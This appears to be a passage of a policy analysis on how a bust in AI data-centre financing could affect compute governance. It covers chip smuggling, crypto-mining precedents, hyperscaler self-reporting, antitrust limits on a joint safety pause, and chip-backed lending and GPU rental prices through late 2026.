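Five days after the listing, Bloomberg reported that two Chinese companies had installed Nvidia's Blackwell chips at a Shanghai data centre with links to Huang. Radar Digital's *Gigabyte traces Blackwell chips from China to Malaysia* (2026) separately reports that the server maker Gigabyte traced a 72-chip Blackwell system in Shanghai to a customer in Malaysia. Chinese documents indicate that the system had served as collateral for a loan of about $14 million. If so, even Nvidia's largest and least portable systems can cross a border and become a new owner's assets before their maker learns where they are.

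Supporters of consolidation can also cite Megaspeed, which was a fast-growing neocloud with obscure ownership, the kind of company they hope a bust would remove. But if the company is removed, its chips still have to go somewhere. Faisal (2026), in *DayOne Cuts Ties With Megaspeed's Malaysian Unit as Nvidia Chip Fallout Widens*, reports that a second landlord plans to end its contract with the company's Malaysian subsidiary within 90 days. The subsidiary rents 18 megawatts, which would be enough for about 9,000 recent Nvidia chips at around 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling. Any chips there will then need a new site or a new owner. A bust would put many neoclouds in that position at once, and most of them would not be under a criminal investigation that keeps officials interested.

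An inspection may not show where the chips are, either. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a committee of the US House of Representatives cites an investigation by The Information into smugglers who knew an inspection was coming. They copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and attached them to other machines.

### What happened to cryptocurrency miners' machines

Cryptocurrency mining has been through two sudden sell-offs of computing hardware. Miners run machines that compete to solve numerical puzzles, and the winners receive new coins. China banned mining in 2021, while Bitcoin was still valuable. This resembles a credit-led bust, since the machines could still earn good money for anyone able to run them. In 2022 Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, stopped using mining, which is closer to a demand-led bust.

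The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance uses miners' internet addresses to estimate where Bitcoin is mined. China's share of the world's mining power fell from 44 per cent in May 2021 to zero in July, and total mining power roughly halved before recovering by the end of the year. The American share rose from 17 per cent in April to 35 per cent in August, and Kazakhstan's from 8 to 18 per cent. Much of the new American capacity was in large sites run by listed companies. Many of these mining machines therefore ended up with owners that were easier to identify, and most did not go to small, hidden sites.

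China's share was back above 20 per cent by September 2021 and was 21 per cent in January 2022, second only to the United States. The Cambridge researchers concluded that miners had gone underground, partly by spreading across small sites and using electricity from outside the public grid. The zero in July was probably false, because miners can disguise their internet addresses. Mining continued on this scale even though it uses a lot of electricity and the government that banned it has unusual powers of surveillance. This is a warning for officials who expect to find AI clusters from their power use, although small mining sites can work independently, while a large training run needs fast links between its chips.

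Ethereum's miners mostly used graphics cards, which also run video games. Just before Ethereum stopped using miners in September 2022, their machines made nearly 900 trillion guesses a second. A good card managed 60 to 100 million, so this was equivalent to between 9 and 15 million cards, or somewhat fewer after excluding specialised machines. Only a fraction of that capacity could profitably mine other currencies, so miners switched cards off or sold them, often one at a time through online marketplaces. Nobody seems to have counted where they all went.

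If AI chips followed the same path, a registry would be very unlikely to keep up. But AI chips have far fewer possible buyers than second-hand graphics cards, which millions of households could use. Most data-centre chips have no video output and come on modules that don't fit an ordinary computer. Their buyers would mostly be businesses, universities and dealers, which leave more of a paper trail than someone buying a card to play games.

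Mining businesses have also become part of the concentrated AI industry. CoreWeave started in 2017 as an Ethereum miner called Atlantic Crypto, and changed its name and began renting out graphics processors two years later. *A top data center provider is spending $500 million* (Amir, 2026) reports that the developer AiOnX is paying that sum for a major stake in the Bitcoin miner Genesis Digital Assets, and plans to turn the miner's sites into AI data centres serving hyperscalers. Scattered computing capacity can therefore come back together when a more profitable use appears. But neither company collected old AI hardware from thousands of small owners. AiOnX wants the sites, since Bitcoin machines can't run AI models, and CoreWeave built its present fleet mostly from new Nvidia chips.

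### Whether a glut would mean less smuggling

All the known smuggling of AI chips happened while the chips were scarce. IAPS's *AI Chip Smuggling into China* attributes it to growing Chinese demand combined with American restrictions. Epoch AI notes that smugglers' customers sometimes paid one and a half to two times the normal price and increasingly wanted the newest chips. Smugglers might have little interest in used H100s that anyone could buy cheaply.

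Demand for smuggled chips, though, depends on how scarce chips are inside China. In April 2025 the United States restricted the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and the Financial Times found that more than $1 billion of other restricted chips reached China over the next three months. When Washington relaxed the rule in July, black-market demand seemed to fall. Demand had responded to what Chinese companies could buy legally. A glut in Texas would not ease their shortage if they still couldn't buy the chips.

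A smuggler's profit depends on the gap between chip prices inside and outside China. Suppose a chip costs $40,000 outside and sells for $60,000 inside, and a bust cuts the outside price to $10,000. If Chinese demand holds up and the inside price falls only to $30,000, the smuggler still makes $20,000 per chip before expenses, and needs only a quarter as much money to buy each one. If the inside price drops to $12,000, the remaining $2,000 may not cover transport, front companies and the risk of prison. A bust confined to Western AI companies would therefore encourage smuggling, while a worldwide collapse in demand would probably discourage it.

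Other changes could keep the Chinese price high. Until recently, Chinese companies could legally rent many restricted chips in foreign data centres, which gave them an alternative to smuggling. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts exports to data centres that supply Chinese companies with significant amounts of compute. Some customers who lose access may look for physical chips instead. More production by Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers would push the price down.

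Officials would have more sales to police after a bust, even if smugglers made less on each chip. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) found that the bureau's enforcement budget had fallen in real terms even as its duties grew. If the number of transfers doubled and the bureau kept the same staff, officials could examine only half as large a share of them.

A credit-led bust wouldn't produce a glut, and competition from companies with cash ought to keep most chips out of small buyers' hands. But a broker who can resell a chip in China at a 50 per cent premium can afford to outbid an honest buyer. The higher bid would tempt a liquidator, whose job is to raise as much money as possible for creditors, and whether the sale went through would depend on how carefully the liquidator checked who was paying.

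## The case that a few large owners would be harder to govern

Even if a few cash-rich companies bought the failed neoclouds' chips and officials knew where nearly every large cluster was, officials might still struggle to enforce a rule that the owners disliked. On this third view, concentration makes rules easier to apply in principle but weakens the officials who have to enforce them. A company that trains models on its own chips has no outside provider to check it, and a government that relies on that company's data centres may hesitate to punish it.

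*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) argues that a few dominant AI and cloud companies can turn economic power into political power, and that an established industry is better able than a young one to delay, weaken or block regulation. The paper isn't about a bust, but a bust that enlarged the dominant companies would make this problem worse.

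### When the provider is its own customer

A know-your-customer rule is designed for cases where the provider and the customer are separate companies. Each keeps its own records, so an official who doubts one set can compare it with the other. When Google trains a Gemini model on its own TPUs, it holds both sets. Skipping the identity check does little harm, since every regulator knows who Google is, but officials lose an independent record of how much compute the run used, which they need to enforce a training-compute threshold.

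Much of the world's compute is already in this position. Epoch AI estimates that Google and Meta own about a third of it and that their frontier labs use roughly half of that, or about 15 per cent of the world total. Outsiders can't see clearly how either company divides its compute. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, but that half includes business customers' use of Gemini as well as chips rented to other companies. Outside estimates from mid-2025 suggest that Meta used about half of its AI compute for frontier AI and most of the rest to select posts and advertisements. If Meta switched 200,000 of its own chips from ranking advertisements to training a model, no other company would have a billing record of the change.

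Heim and colleagues' proposal to apply the same duties to internal use would close the legal loophole, but the company would then be reporting on itself. A bust could make such self-reporting more common. Meta began renting large amounts of compute from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave in late 2025. While CoreWeave owns the chips Meta rents from it, its bills provide an outside record of part of Meta's compute use. If CoreWeave failed and Meta bought the chips, that record would end.

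The invented compliance rates from the optimistic case, 70 per cent for small providers and 95 per cent for large ones, can be used to estimate how much self-supervision might matter. Suppose again that a bust moves 10 per cent of the world's compute from small providers to large ones. Before the move, 7 of those 10 percentage points complied. If the new owners rent out half of this compute and keep half for their own labs, the rented half contributes 4.75 points. The owners would then need to comply on only 45 per cent of their own use to match the earlier coverage. That rate is low enough that self-supervision shrinks the benefit of consolidation but probably doesn't cancel it. However, this average can hide the most important case, because one concealed frontier run could be more dangerous than hundreds of unreported small ones.

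### Providers that own part of their customers

A compute provider and an AI developer can share interests even if they are separate companies. Heim and colleagues warn that providers and developers with close financial ties have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting", because both profit from rapid progress in AI.

Microsoft owns roughly 27 per cent of OpenAI, a stake worth about $135 billion according to Sharma (2026), in *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays*. Amazon's earnings in the first quarter of 2026 included $16.8 billion from its stake in Anthropic. If an honest report about a training run led to a delay that cut OpenAI's value by 10 per cent, the value of Microsoft's stake would fall by $13.5 billion, whereas a provider with no stake would risk only the customer's business.

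Sharma also describes documents from Elon Musk's court case against OpenAI. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, feared that OpenAI might leave for Amazon's cloud and share a breakthrough with a competitor. During the crisis of November 2023, Microsoft executives also gave their views on who should sit on OpenAI's board. A provider that fears losing a customer may be a poor choice to police it.

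Even so, the collusion warning is an untested prediction based on incentives. American cloud companies have had no binding duty to report, so they have had no such reports to falsify. A company of Microsoft's size could also lose a great deal if an employee exposed a false report.

Barnett (2026), in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, argues that the partnerships most likely reflect an efficient division of labour, in which large platforms supply money and computing infrastructure and other companies develop the models. Barnett may be right, but the conflict of interest remains, because an efficient partnership gives both sides good reason to protect what they are building together.

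Heim and colleagues suggest extra outside scrutiny and a scheme for whistleblowers. In the longer term, they think governments may need to require providers to stay sufficiently independent of their customers, and make an operating licence or access to the newest chips depend on it. They also suggest limiting the closest partnerships, including through antitrust law. Governments could take these steps without a bust, but a bust might make them more urgent. A developer that ran out of money might sell its provider a bigger stake, or the whole company, and the provider would then be checking itself.

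### Rivals that rent to each other

Some developers rent compute from competitors. OpenAI and Meta have both signed cloud deals with Google. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to lease Colossus 1 from SpaceX, which also owns the developer of the rival Grok models. The site has more than 300 megawatts of capacity and over 220,000 Nvidia chips, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026).

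A competitor has less reason than an investor to lie on a customer's behalf, so it might make a better inspector. But it also has commercial reasons to cut the customer off. After the deal, Musk wrote that SpaceX reserved the right to take back the compute if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. The formal press release did not include this condition (Fortune, 2026). The software developer Simon Willison pointed out that Musk would presumably decide what counted as harm, and called this a new supply-chain risk for Anthropic.

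Even the length of the lease was unclear. According to Gizmodo, SpaceX said in a stock-market filing that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, though either side could end the deal with 90 days' notice. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* reports that Musk described a 180-day commitment, followed by the same right to cancel. Musk also said SpaceX might need the compute back if supplies became very tight.

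Colossus 1 has about a quarter as much compute as Anthropic used in total at the end of 2025. An owner who can withdraw that much on three months' notice has considerable power over a competitor. Supporters of cloud regulation want providers to cut off customers that break public rules, with a process for appeal, whereas Musk claimed the right to enforce a private rule. A regulator that relied on such owners would have to work out whether they cut off a customer for safety or for competitive advantage. But an owner receiving $15 billion a year in rent might also be reluctant to look closely at how the chips are used.

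### Why this boom may leave its owners stronger

Earlier infrastructure booms also ended in consolidation. American railways merged after the panic of 1873, and by the early 1900s seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of the track. Yet the owners could not keep most of the value that railways created for other people, Kshirsagar explains in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, an analysis for Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy.

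Kshirsagar gives several reasons why railways didn't take more of farmers' profits. Railways charged by weight and distance, so a farmer who grew a more valuable crop kept the extra money. They also couldn't easily see which farms were most profitable, and they lacked the skills to run farms. Electricity companies and telecoms carriers faced similar limits. Their investors lost fortunes, but factories kept their cheap power and internet companies kept using fibre laid in the 1990s.

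Cloud companies have more freedom. No regulator caps the price of using an AI model, and a company that runs models for others can see from usage which of its customers' products are succeeding and offer a competing one. Microsoft and Google already sell office software and much else. Chips also go out of date far faster than railway track. Kshirsagar puts their useful life at one to three years, so new companies could not rely for long on chips left over from a bust. The survivors would be those with enough cash to keep buying new chips, and Kshirsagar names Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta.

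This argument is about profits, and a profitable company can still obey the law. Profits matter here because they pay for lobbying and lawyers and let a company wait out a regulator. Kshirsagar describes OpenAI as dependent on Microsoft and Anthropic as tied to Amazon, but by May 2026 OpenAI had also signed with Google and Amazon, and Anthropic had added CoreWeave and SpaceX. Rising rental prices in 2026 suggest that chips can stay useful for longer than Kshirsagar expects while demand is strong. However, a bust that closed several neoclouds would leave developers with fewer providers and could bring back some of the old dependence.

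### Punishing a company the government needs

The American government and armed forces rely on commercial clouds so heavily that Narechania and Sitaraman call the owners "mission-critical" providers of national infrastructure. Customers cannot easily restart their systems on another company's cloud, because the services are not designed to work together. A regulator that shut down a large provider's data centres for breaking a compute rule might also shut down hospitals, banks and other government departments.

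Suspending a provider becomes harder as the market becomes more concentrated. If a regulator suspended one of 200 equal providers, the other 199 could probably absorb its customers, but four providers would find it much harder to absorb the customers of a fifth. The regulator and the provider would both know this, so a threat of suspension would not be very convincing.

Officials could impose fines instead, but they would have to be enormous. A fine of $500 million, a thousand times the one that got American banks' attention in 1985, would equal about five and a half hours of the five hyperscalers' projected capital spending for 2026. A regulator could also more credibly threaten to suspend only a company's largest training runs, leaving its ordinary customers unaffected. But it would need to know what each chip was being used for, and it might have to get that information from the company.

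Both this dependence on the industry's knowledge and lobbying can lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. Narechania and Sitaraman cite research showing that companies and trade associations have outsized influence on policy, including taxes and labour law as well as rules for their own industries. Two hundred neoclouds with different customers and debts would find it hard to agree on what to ask for, but five hyperscalers might agree quickly.

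The Pentagon has shown that a government will act against an important AI supplier. It designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over limits on military uses of Claude. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* reports that a federal judge in California granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction in March 2026. But in September an appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The case is only weak evidence that officials would be as tough on a cloud owner, because Anthropic supplies models, which the Pentagon can buy from several other companies, and was resisting the government's wishes rather than breaking a safety rule.

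### Would a crash cost the companies their influence?

Remmelt Ellen, who worries about what researchers could do with cheap compute after a crash, also sees a political opportunity in one. As funding dried up and journalists turned hostile, executives would be distracted and politicians would have less reason to please them. Ellen argues that for a short period critics could get governments to enforce existing laws and add new ones, including limits on compute. Artists, environmentalists, exploited workers and campaigners against disinformation all have complaints about AI companies, and could support the same restrictions for different reasons.

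Ellen accepts that rules specific to artificial general intelligence would become harder to pass, because a crash would convince many people that it was never coming. This is a serious problem for compute governance, whose main purpose is to control the most powerful systems. Voters angry about electricity bills might support a limit on data centres without caring whether developers report their training runs. Ellen has also become less optimistic about the plan since first proposing it, partly because of the Trump administration's ties to technology investors.

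A crash might also give the companies that ended up owning the chips more political power relative to the rest of the industry. It would hurt neoclouds and AI developers most, while Amazon would still have its retail business and Google its advertising. Ellen's opportunity seems most likely after a demand-led bust, when the hyperscalers would have to explain their own losses. After a credit-led bust, they would probably look prudent.

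Past busts don't show clearly how long such an opportunity lasts. Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act, the first federal law regulating railways, fourteen years after the panic of 1873, and Kshirsagar notes that effective limits took nearly two more decades. Regulation of the electricity industry came much faster after its bust.

### Electricity after Samuel Insull

Insull built a large group of American electricity companies in the 1920s. When it collapsed in 1932, investors lost more than $2 billion, or nearly $50 billion in today's money. State commissions could supervise a local power company, but they had little control over a parent company in another state. In 1935, Congress passed the Public Utility Holding Company Act to break up the remaining groups, and it forced many of them into simpler and smaller pieces.

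The history of electricity regulation is good evidence that officials can supervise a concentrated industry. Most customers could buy from only one electricity company, but commissions limited its prices to its costs plus a reasonable return. Standard rates made it harder for the company to charge one factory more than another. Manufacturers reorganised their production around cheap electricity and kept much of the gain. Power plants from the 1920s and 1930s ran for forty or fifty years.

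Supervision also had its failures. Congress acted only after investors had lost their money, and it repealed the act in 2005. Large mergers have now returned, and Sharma criticises a proposed $420 billion merger between the utilities Dominion Energy and NextEra, which the companies have promoted partly by citing expected demand from data centres. If that demand does not appear, households could have to pay for the unused equipment, so Sharma wants regulators to separate the ordinary utility business from the data-centre business.

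A compute regulator could copy some of this. Officials can measure chip use much as they measure electricity, and they can make a company keep separate accounts for separate activities. But a compute regulator would need to know what customers did with the chips, while an electricity commission mostly needs to know how much power a company sold and what it cost to produce. The regulator would also be overseeing an industry that replaces its equipment every few years. The history also supports consolidation less than it first seems to, because Congress made the electricity groups smaller and simpler before regulators supervised them closely.

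Some critics of the AI industry would follow the same order. Sharma wants antitrust officials to unwind the stakes that cloud companies hold in developers. Narechania and Sitaraman discuss rules that would separate parts of the business, duties to treat customers equally, and publicly owned alternatives. Separation would restore the independent providers that customer checks depend on, and there could still be only a few of them. On this point, antitrust policy and compute governance would support each other.

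### Agreements among a few companies

A small group of owners could also agree on limits without waiting for a law, probably faster than dozens of companies could. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for AI companies to slow down together. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that OpenAI's head of policy then revealed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks.

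Six days after the essay, four subscribers to AI services sued the four companies. Huamani (2026) reports in the Associated Press article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs accept any company's right to slow down alone but object to companies doing so together, because they say customers would get less for their money. Their evidence is public statements and press reports. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver from the government, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had replied that the work need not wait for one. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs present the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead without one as proof of intent.

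The legal risk remains even if this lawsuit fails. American courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms, but they condemn some agreements to restrict output without considering the reasons. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, thinks a joint pause could be one of these. Safety may not be a defence, since the Supreme Court once rejected an engineers' association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

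Felstead points out that in any serious pause, the companies would need firm commitments, notification, verification and consequences for cheating to trust each other, and that each of these would help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed. Each company could avoid most of the risk by deciding for itself, but then it would have little assurance that the others would stop. An intermediate design, with each company signing a separate contract with the same auditor, would be easier to defend but still risky.

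A general antitrust exemption has little support. Most of the antitrust experts whose views appear in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed one but welcomed government guidance. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety to justify standards that suppress competition. The Trump administration has called the companies' request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, and Hanley and Rao (2026) call it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. The lawyer Evan Miller is less worried about the lack of an exemption, arguing in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law already leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

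A law requiring the limits would remove most of the problem because, as Felstead notes, companies that obey a binding rule are not conspiring. The same applies to customer checks. If five cloud companies privately agreed to refuse a suspicious customer, the customer could accuse them of an illegal boycott, but it would have a much weaker case if a statute required each company to refuse. Having fewer owners therefore helps most with voluntary agreements, which are legally risky. Legislation is safer, but those same owners can lobby the legislature.

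## Who would take over the chips of failed cloud companies

When a neocloud borrows against its chips, the loan agreement specifies who may take them if the company stops paying. The chips could still end up with a large company, a lender or a broker, depending on how the bust happens. Buyers with cheap capital will want the chips if they still earn money, but hardly anyone may want chips that have no paying customers.

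### How neoclouds borrow against chips

For each big deal, a neocloud usually sets up a separate company, called a special-purpose vehicle, that borrows money, buys the chips and collects the customer's rent. If the vehicle stops repaying its loans, its lenders can seize the chips. *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* (2026), from the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors, examines seven of CoreWeave's loan agreements and finds that each deal's income goes first to that deal's lenders, and CoreWeave gets what remains.

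Lenders care more about the customer than about the neocloud. *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026) explains that lenders look for a contract of about five years in which a company with a strong credit rating promises to pay whether or not it uses the chips. With such a contract, they typically lend 70 to 80 per cent of the chips' value. CoreWeave paid 5.9 per cent interest on part of a loan that relied on a contract with Meta, about 0.9 percentage points more than Meta paid on its own five-year bonds. Investors wanted about 10 per cent to lend to CoreWeave without collateral.

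Lenders also try to get their money back while the chips are still useful. CoreWeave spreads the cost of its servers over six years in its accounts, but several of its loans must be repaid in about four and a half. The customer contracts that support a loan may be shorter still. Global Data Center Hub's *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five* (2026) describes a five-year, $2.6 billion loan from August whose supporting contracts last about three years on average. For the remaining two years, the lenders depend on CoreWeave finding new customers at a good price.

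### What lenders can do after a default

If the customer is still paying, the easiest solution is a new loan or more time to repay. The neocloud keeps its chips and nothing changes for a regulator. If lenders have lost confidence in the managers, they can push for a sale of the whole company, so that the new owner gets the staff, contracts and buildings along with the chips. Analysts interviewed for *What happens if your neocloud fails?* (Kulp, 2026) expected something similar. One predicted a "typical restructuring" with little effect on customers, because the chips and data centres would still be worth something.

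Lenders can also take over a cluster and rent it out themselves. *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth* (McNulty, 2026) describes a $5 billion debt package that Morgan Stanley arranged for xAI in June 2025. If xAI defaulted, its lenders reportedly had the right to take over the 200,000 chips at Colossus and rent them to other AI companies until they had recovered their money. A default is less likely now that xAI belongs to SpaceX, but Anthropic's lease shows that another AI company will pay for the site. Lenders who seized Colossus could try to keep the same tenant. If they succeeded, a regulator would be dealing with a new landlord, but the chips would stay in the same building.

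Lenders that took over a failed company's cluster would need people who know how to run it. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the training run was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, and faulty chips or chip memory caused 220 of those interruptions. McNulty calculates that about 9 per cent of chips fail in a year at that rate, which would mean roughly 50 failures a day at Colossus. Some faulty chips keep running and give wrong answers. The operations team knows which racks overheat and which cooling loops are unreliable, and much of that knowledge isn't written down. If the team left during a bankruptcy, the cluster would be much less valuable to the lenders, even with the same hardware.

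The remaining option is to switch off the machines and sell them in lots, which is usually the worst choice for a lender with a paying tenant. Under CoreWeave's published contracts, the customer's duty to pay depends on CoreWeave delivering the service (Cape Fear Advisors, *CoreWeave*, 2026), so a lender that unplugs the servers also loses the rent. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that recent five-year contracts pay between $9.7 million and $18.7 million a year for each megawatt of capacity. At those rates, a 100-megawatt site would lose between $81 million and $156 million each month it stood idle, before any saving on electricity.

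Selling the chips in lots makes more sense when no customer is renting them. It may also happen when the neocloud's landlord wants the building back, or when the chips are so old that newer ones would make better use of the power.

### Who loses on a billion-dollar cluster

In *Are the Neoclouds Done?*, Feeley (2026) gives an example with invented figures. A neocloud buys a cluster for $1 billion, with $700 million of debt and $300 million from its shareholders. Over two years the cluster's resale value falls by 57 per cent, to $430 million. That percentage is the fall in H100 rental prices between the second half of 2023 and October 2025, and Feeley assumes that resale prices follow rents.

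If the neocloud defaults at that point and has repaid none of the loan, its shareholders lose their $300 million. The lenders sell the cluster for $430 million and lose $270 million, recovering about 61% of their loan before sale costs. Anyone who lent to the parent company without collateral gets nothing from this cluster.

Feeley's figures leave out loan repayments, and the losses are much smaller if the neocloud has been making them. Suppose it repays the $700 million in equal monthly instalments over four and a half years, roughly as CoreWeave's recent loans require. After two years it owes $389 million, and a sale at $430 million repays the lenders in full. If the instalments start six months later, it owes $467 million and the lenders lose $37 million. A loss as large as Feeley's therefore requires either a customer that stops paying early or a loan that falls due in a single payment.

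Feeley argues that refinancing is the bigger danger. A neocloud with $700 million due after two years will probably want a new loan to repay the old one. A new lender offering 70 per cent of the cluster's value would provide only $301 million, and the neocloud would have to find the other $399 million elsewhere. It could fail even with every chip rented out. Feeley expects many neoclouds to fail this way, and thinks consolidation will be fast because refinancing dates are fixed.

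Feeley also thinks that buyers of a failed neocloud will pay mainly for its powered site rather than its chips, because the site saves them years. Nvidia makes more chips every quarter, but the median American power project completed in 2025 took 61 months from its grid connection request to the start of operation. Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion to secure land, power and buildings for OpenAI in Ohio.

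Powered sites may become less scarce. In *Datacenters 2027*, Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) count more than 24 gigawatts of data centres in an advanced stage of construction at 40 campuses, all due in 2027. They suggest that the shortage could move to chips. If that happens, buyers will compete for the chips as well as the sites.

Feeley's argument also suggests that consolidation might not keep chips with known owners. A hyperscaler that buys a site for its power has a good reason to fill it with the newest chips, which do more work with the same electricity. It may then sell the old chips, in which case a large, well-known company would own the site but the chips would go to whoever bought them.

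### The credit squeeze of October to December 2026

On 13 October 2026 the investor Chamath Palihapitiya posted a chart showing that the yield on $1.25 billion of CoreWeave's bonds had briefly passed 15 per cent. A bond's yield rises as its price falls, and roughly indicates what the company would have to pay to borrow more. CoreWeave's shares fell more than 15 per cent the next day, and shares in three other data-centre companies fell more than 10 per cent, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Shares of Oracle, neoclouds drop on CoreWeave debt concerns*. CoreWeave reportedly had $50 billion of outstanding obligations, but it also had $104 billion of expected contract revenue, much of it from Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI. Its chief executive told employees that the market was acting irrationally.

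Still, on 10 November CoreWeave's managers said they did not intend to issue more unsecured debt through 2027 at current yields. They planned to rely instead on chip-backed loans, suppliers' credit, the company's cash flow and advance payments from customers. They expected about $9 billion in customer prepayments and deposits within three months.

CoreWeave could still borrow against its chips when they were for a Meta contract. In early December it raised $4.35 billion this way for six years. The Chinese financial site 金融界 (2026), in *认购订单超100亿美元* ("Orders exceed $10 billion"), gives the price as 3 percentage points above the benchmark rate. Investors offered about twice what CoreWeave wanted, even if orders were nearer the $8 billion-plus reported in EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Sets Terms on $4.3 Billion GPU-Backed Loan as Stock Slips* (2026). While banks were preparing the deal, Ehsan (2026),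 in *CoreWeave Can Now Borrow at 7% With Meta's Name on the Loan*, noted that its rate was far below what CoreWeave's own bondholders demanded. Even so, the squeeze had made Meta-backed loans more expensive, since a similar one in March had cost only 2.25 points above the benchmark.

Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting*, collected the rates on these and other deals from company filings.

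| Financing | Annual cost | What the lender relies on |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, $8.5 billion loan of March 2026 | 7% | Meta's contract and the chips |
| SpaceX, lease of chips worth up to $51.3 billion, terms filed on 4 December | 8.28% | SpaceX's own credit |
| CoreWeave, loan running to May 2031 | 9% | Chips, contracts and CoreWeave's guarantee |
| CoreWeave, $2.6 billion loan of August 2026 | 11% | Chips, contracts and CoreWeave's guarantee |
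| CoreWeave, first loan, from July 2023 | 15% | Chips, contracts and CoreWeave's guarantee |
| Fermi, loans for turbines and other equipment | 12.3–16.9% | Equipment at a site with no firm tenant |

Nebius could still borrow too, but for a shorter time. In July Nebius (2026) announced its first secured debt, of $775 million, and in August it sold $5 billion of convertible notes, which holders can exchange for shares. In October it secured a $3.5 billion credit facility from Citi, which Second Order by TKN's *Neoclouds Stack* (2026) describes as a 364-day bridge loan, taken while the market for riskier bonds was shut ahead of the American midterm elections. Nebius therefore has to find other funding within a year of drawing the loan. EconoTimes' *Nebius Secures Citi Credit Access While Convertible Notes Preserve Dilution Risk* (2026) reports that Nebius also agreed to exchange $800 million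 of older notes for about 15.8 million shares, which reduces its debt but leaves existing shareholders with a smaller stake.

Core Scientific, another data-centre company, closed a 364-day loan and drew $925 million. The interest margin rises in steps from 3.5 to 4.75 percentage points, so the company pays a higher rate the longer it takes to repay. Other deals were still unfinished on 5 December. A $3.1 billion loan to ZanKore in Indonesia missed its October target for bringing in more lenders, and nobody had confirmed that Nvidia's planned $1 billion for Nscale had arrived in November.

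Feeley quotes Elon Musk's claim that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off" companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centres. Musk predicted "guppy-level death and consolidation" among more than 200 neoclouds. He has an interest in saying this because he heads SpaceX, which has revenue from rockets and satellite internet, and CoreWeave's December loan shows that his claim about debt markets is too strong. A neocloud with a Meta contract can still borrow billions, though one that rents to start-ups by the month is in a much worse position.

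Insurance rules widen that gap. Life insurers are among the biggest lenders to data centres. By Feeley's figures, American rules make them set aside about $1 million of capital for every $100 million they lend to a borrower rated A-, but about $9.5 million if the borrower is rated B. A neocloud that loses its good rating can therefore also lose its most patient lenders.

### Whether rental prices recovered

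Reports about GPU rental prices in 2026 seem to conflict. In April, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that H100 rents had risen 40 per cent and described a rush for chips at both hyperscalers and neoclouds. Epoch AI's figures for the spring also show a rise. Yet in October Feeley cited a 57 per cent fall and saw no sustained recovery.

The reports conflict mostly because of their dates. The fall Feeley reports ends in October 2025, before the rise. A price that falls 57 per cent and then rises 40 per cent is still about 40 per cent below where it started, so both reports can be right. In Feeley's illustration, a 40 per cent rise would lift the cluster's value from $430 million to about $600 million. That is less than the original $700 million loan, but enough to repay the lenders if the neocloud has paid at least one year of instalments.

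The calculation is rough because the sources measure different things. Feeley used an index that, according to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, blends prices from hyperscalers, neoclouds and online marketplaces with surveys of contracts. SemiAnalysis published the 40 per cent figure alongside an index of one-year contracts. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares a mid-October transaction price of $2.74 with a median advertised price of $3.53. TrendForce reported that in an earlier price fall, small providers cut their rents while the hyperscalers left theirs largely unchanged. A lender valuing a failed neocloud's chips should therefore give little weight to Amazon's price list.

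In October, CoreWeave disclosed that three-to-six-month contracts paid about $40 million per megawatt a year, two to four times as much as the five-year contracts. Some of the five-year contracts may have been signed before prices rose, but the gap also suggests that customers urgently wanted compute and did not expect it to stay so expensive.

Prices then fell. In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic was handing chips back to SpaceX, and that SpaceX had cut its rental price for Nvidia's Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11. Brokers said some start-ups were quietly trying to rent out servers they had committed to but didn't need, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*.

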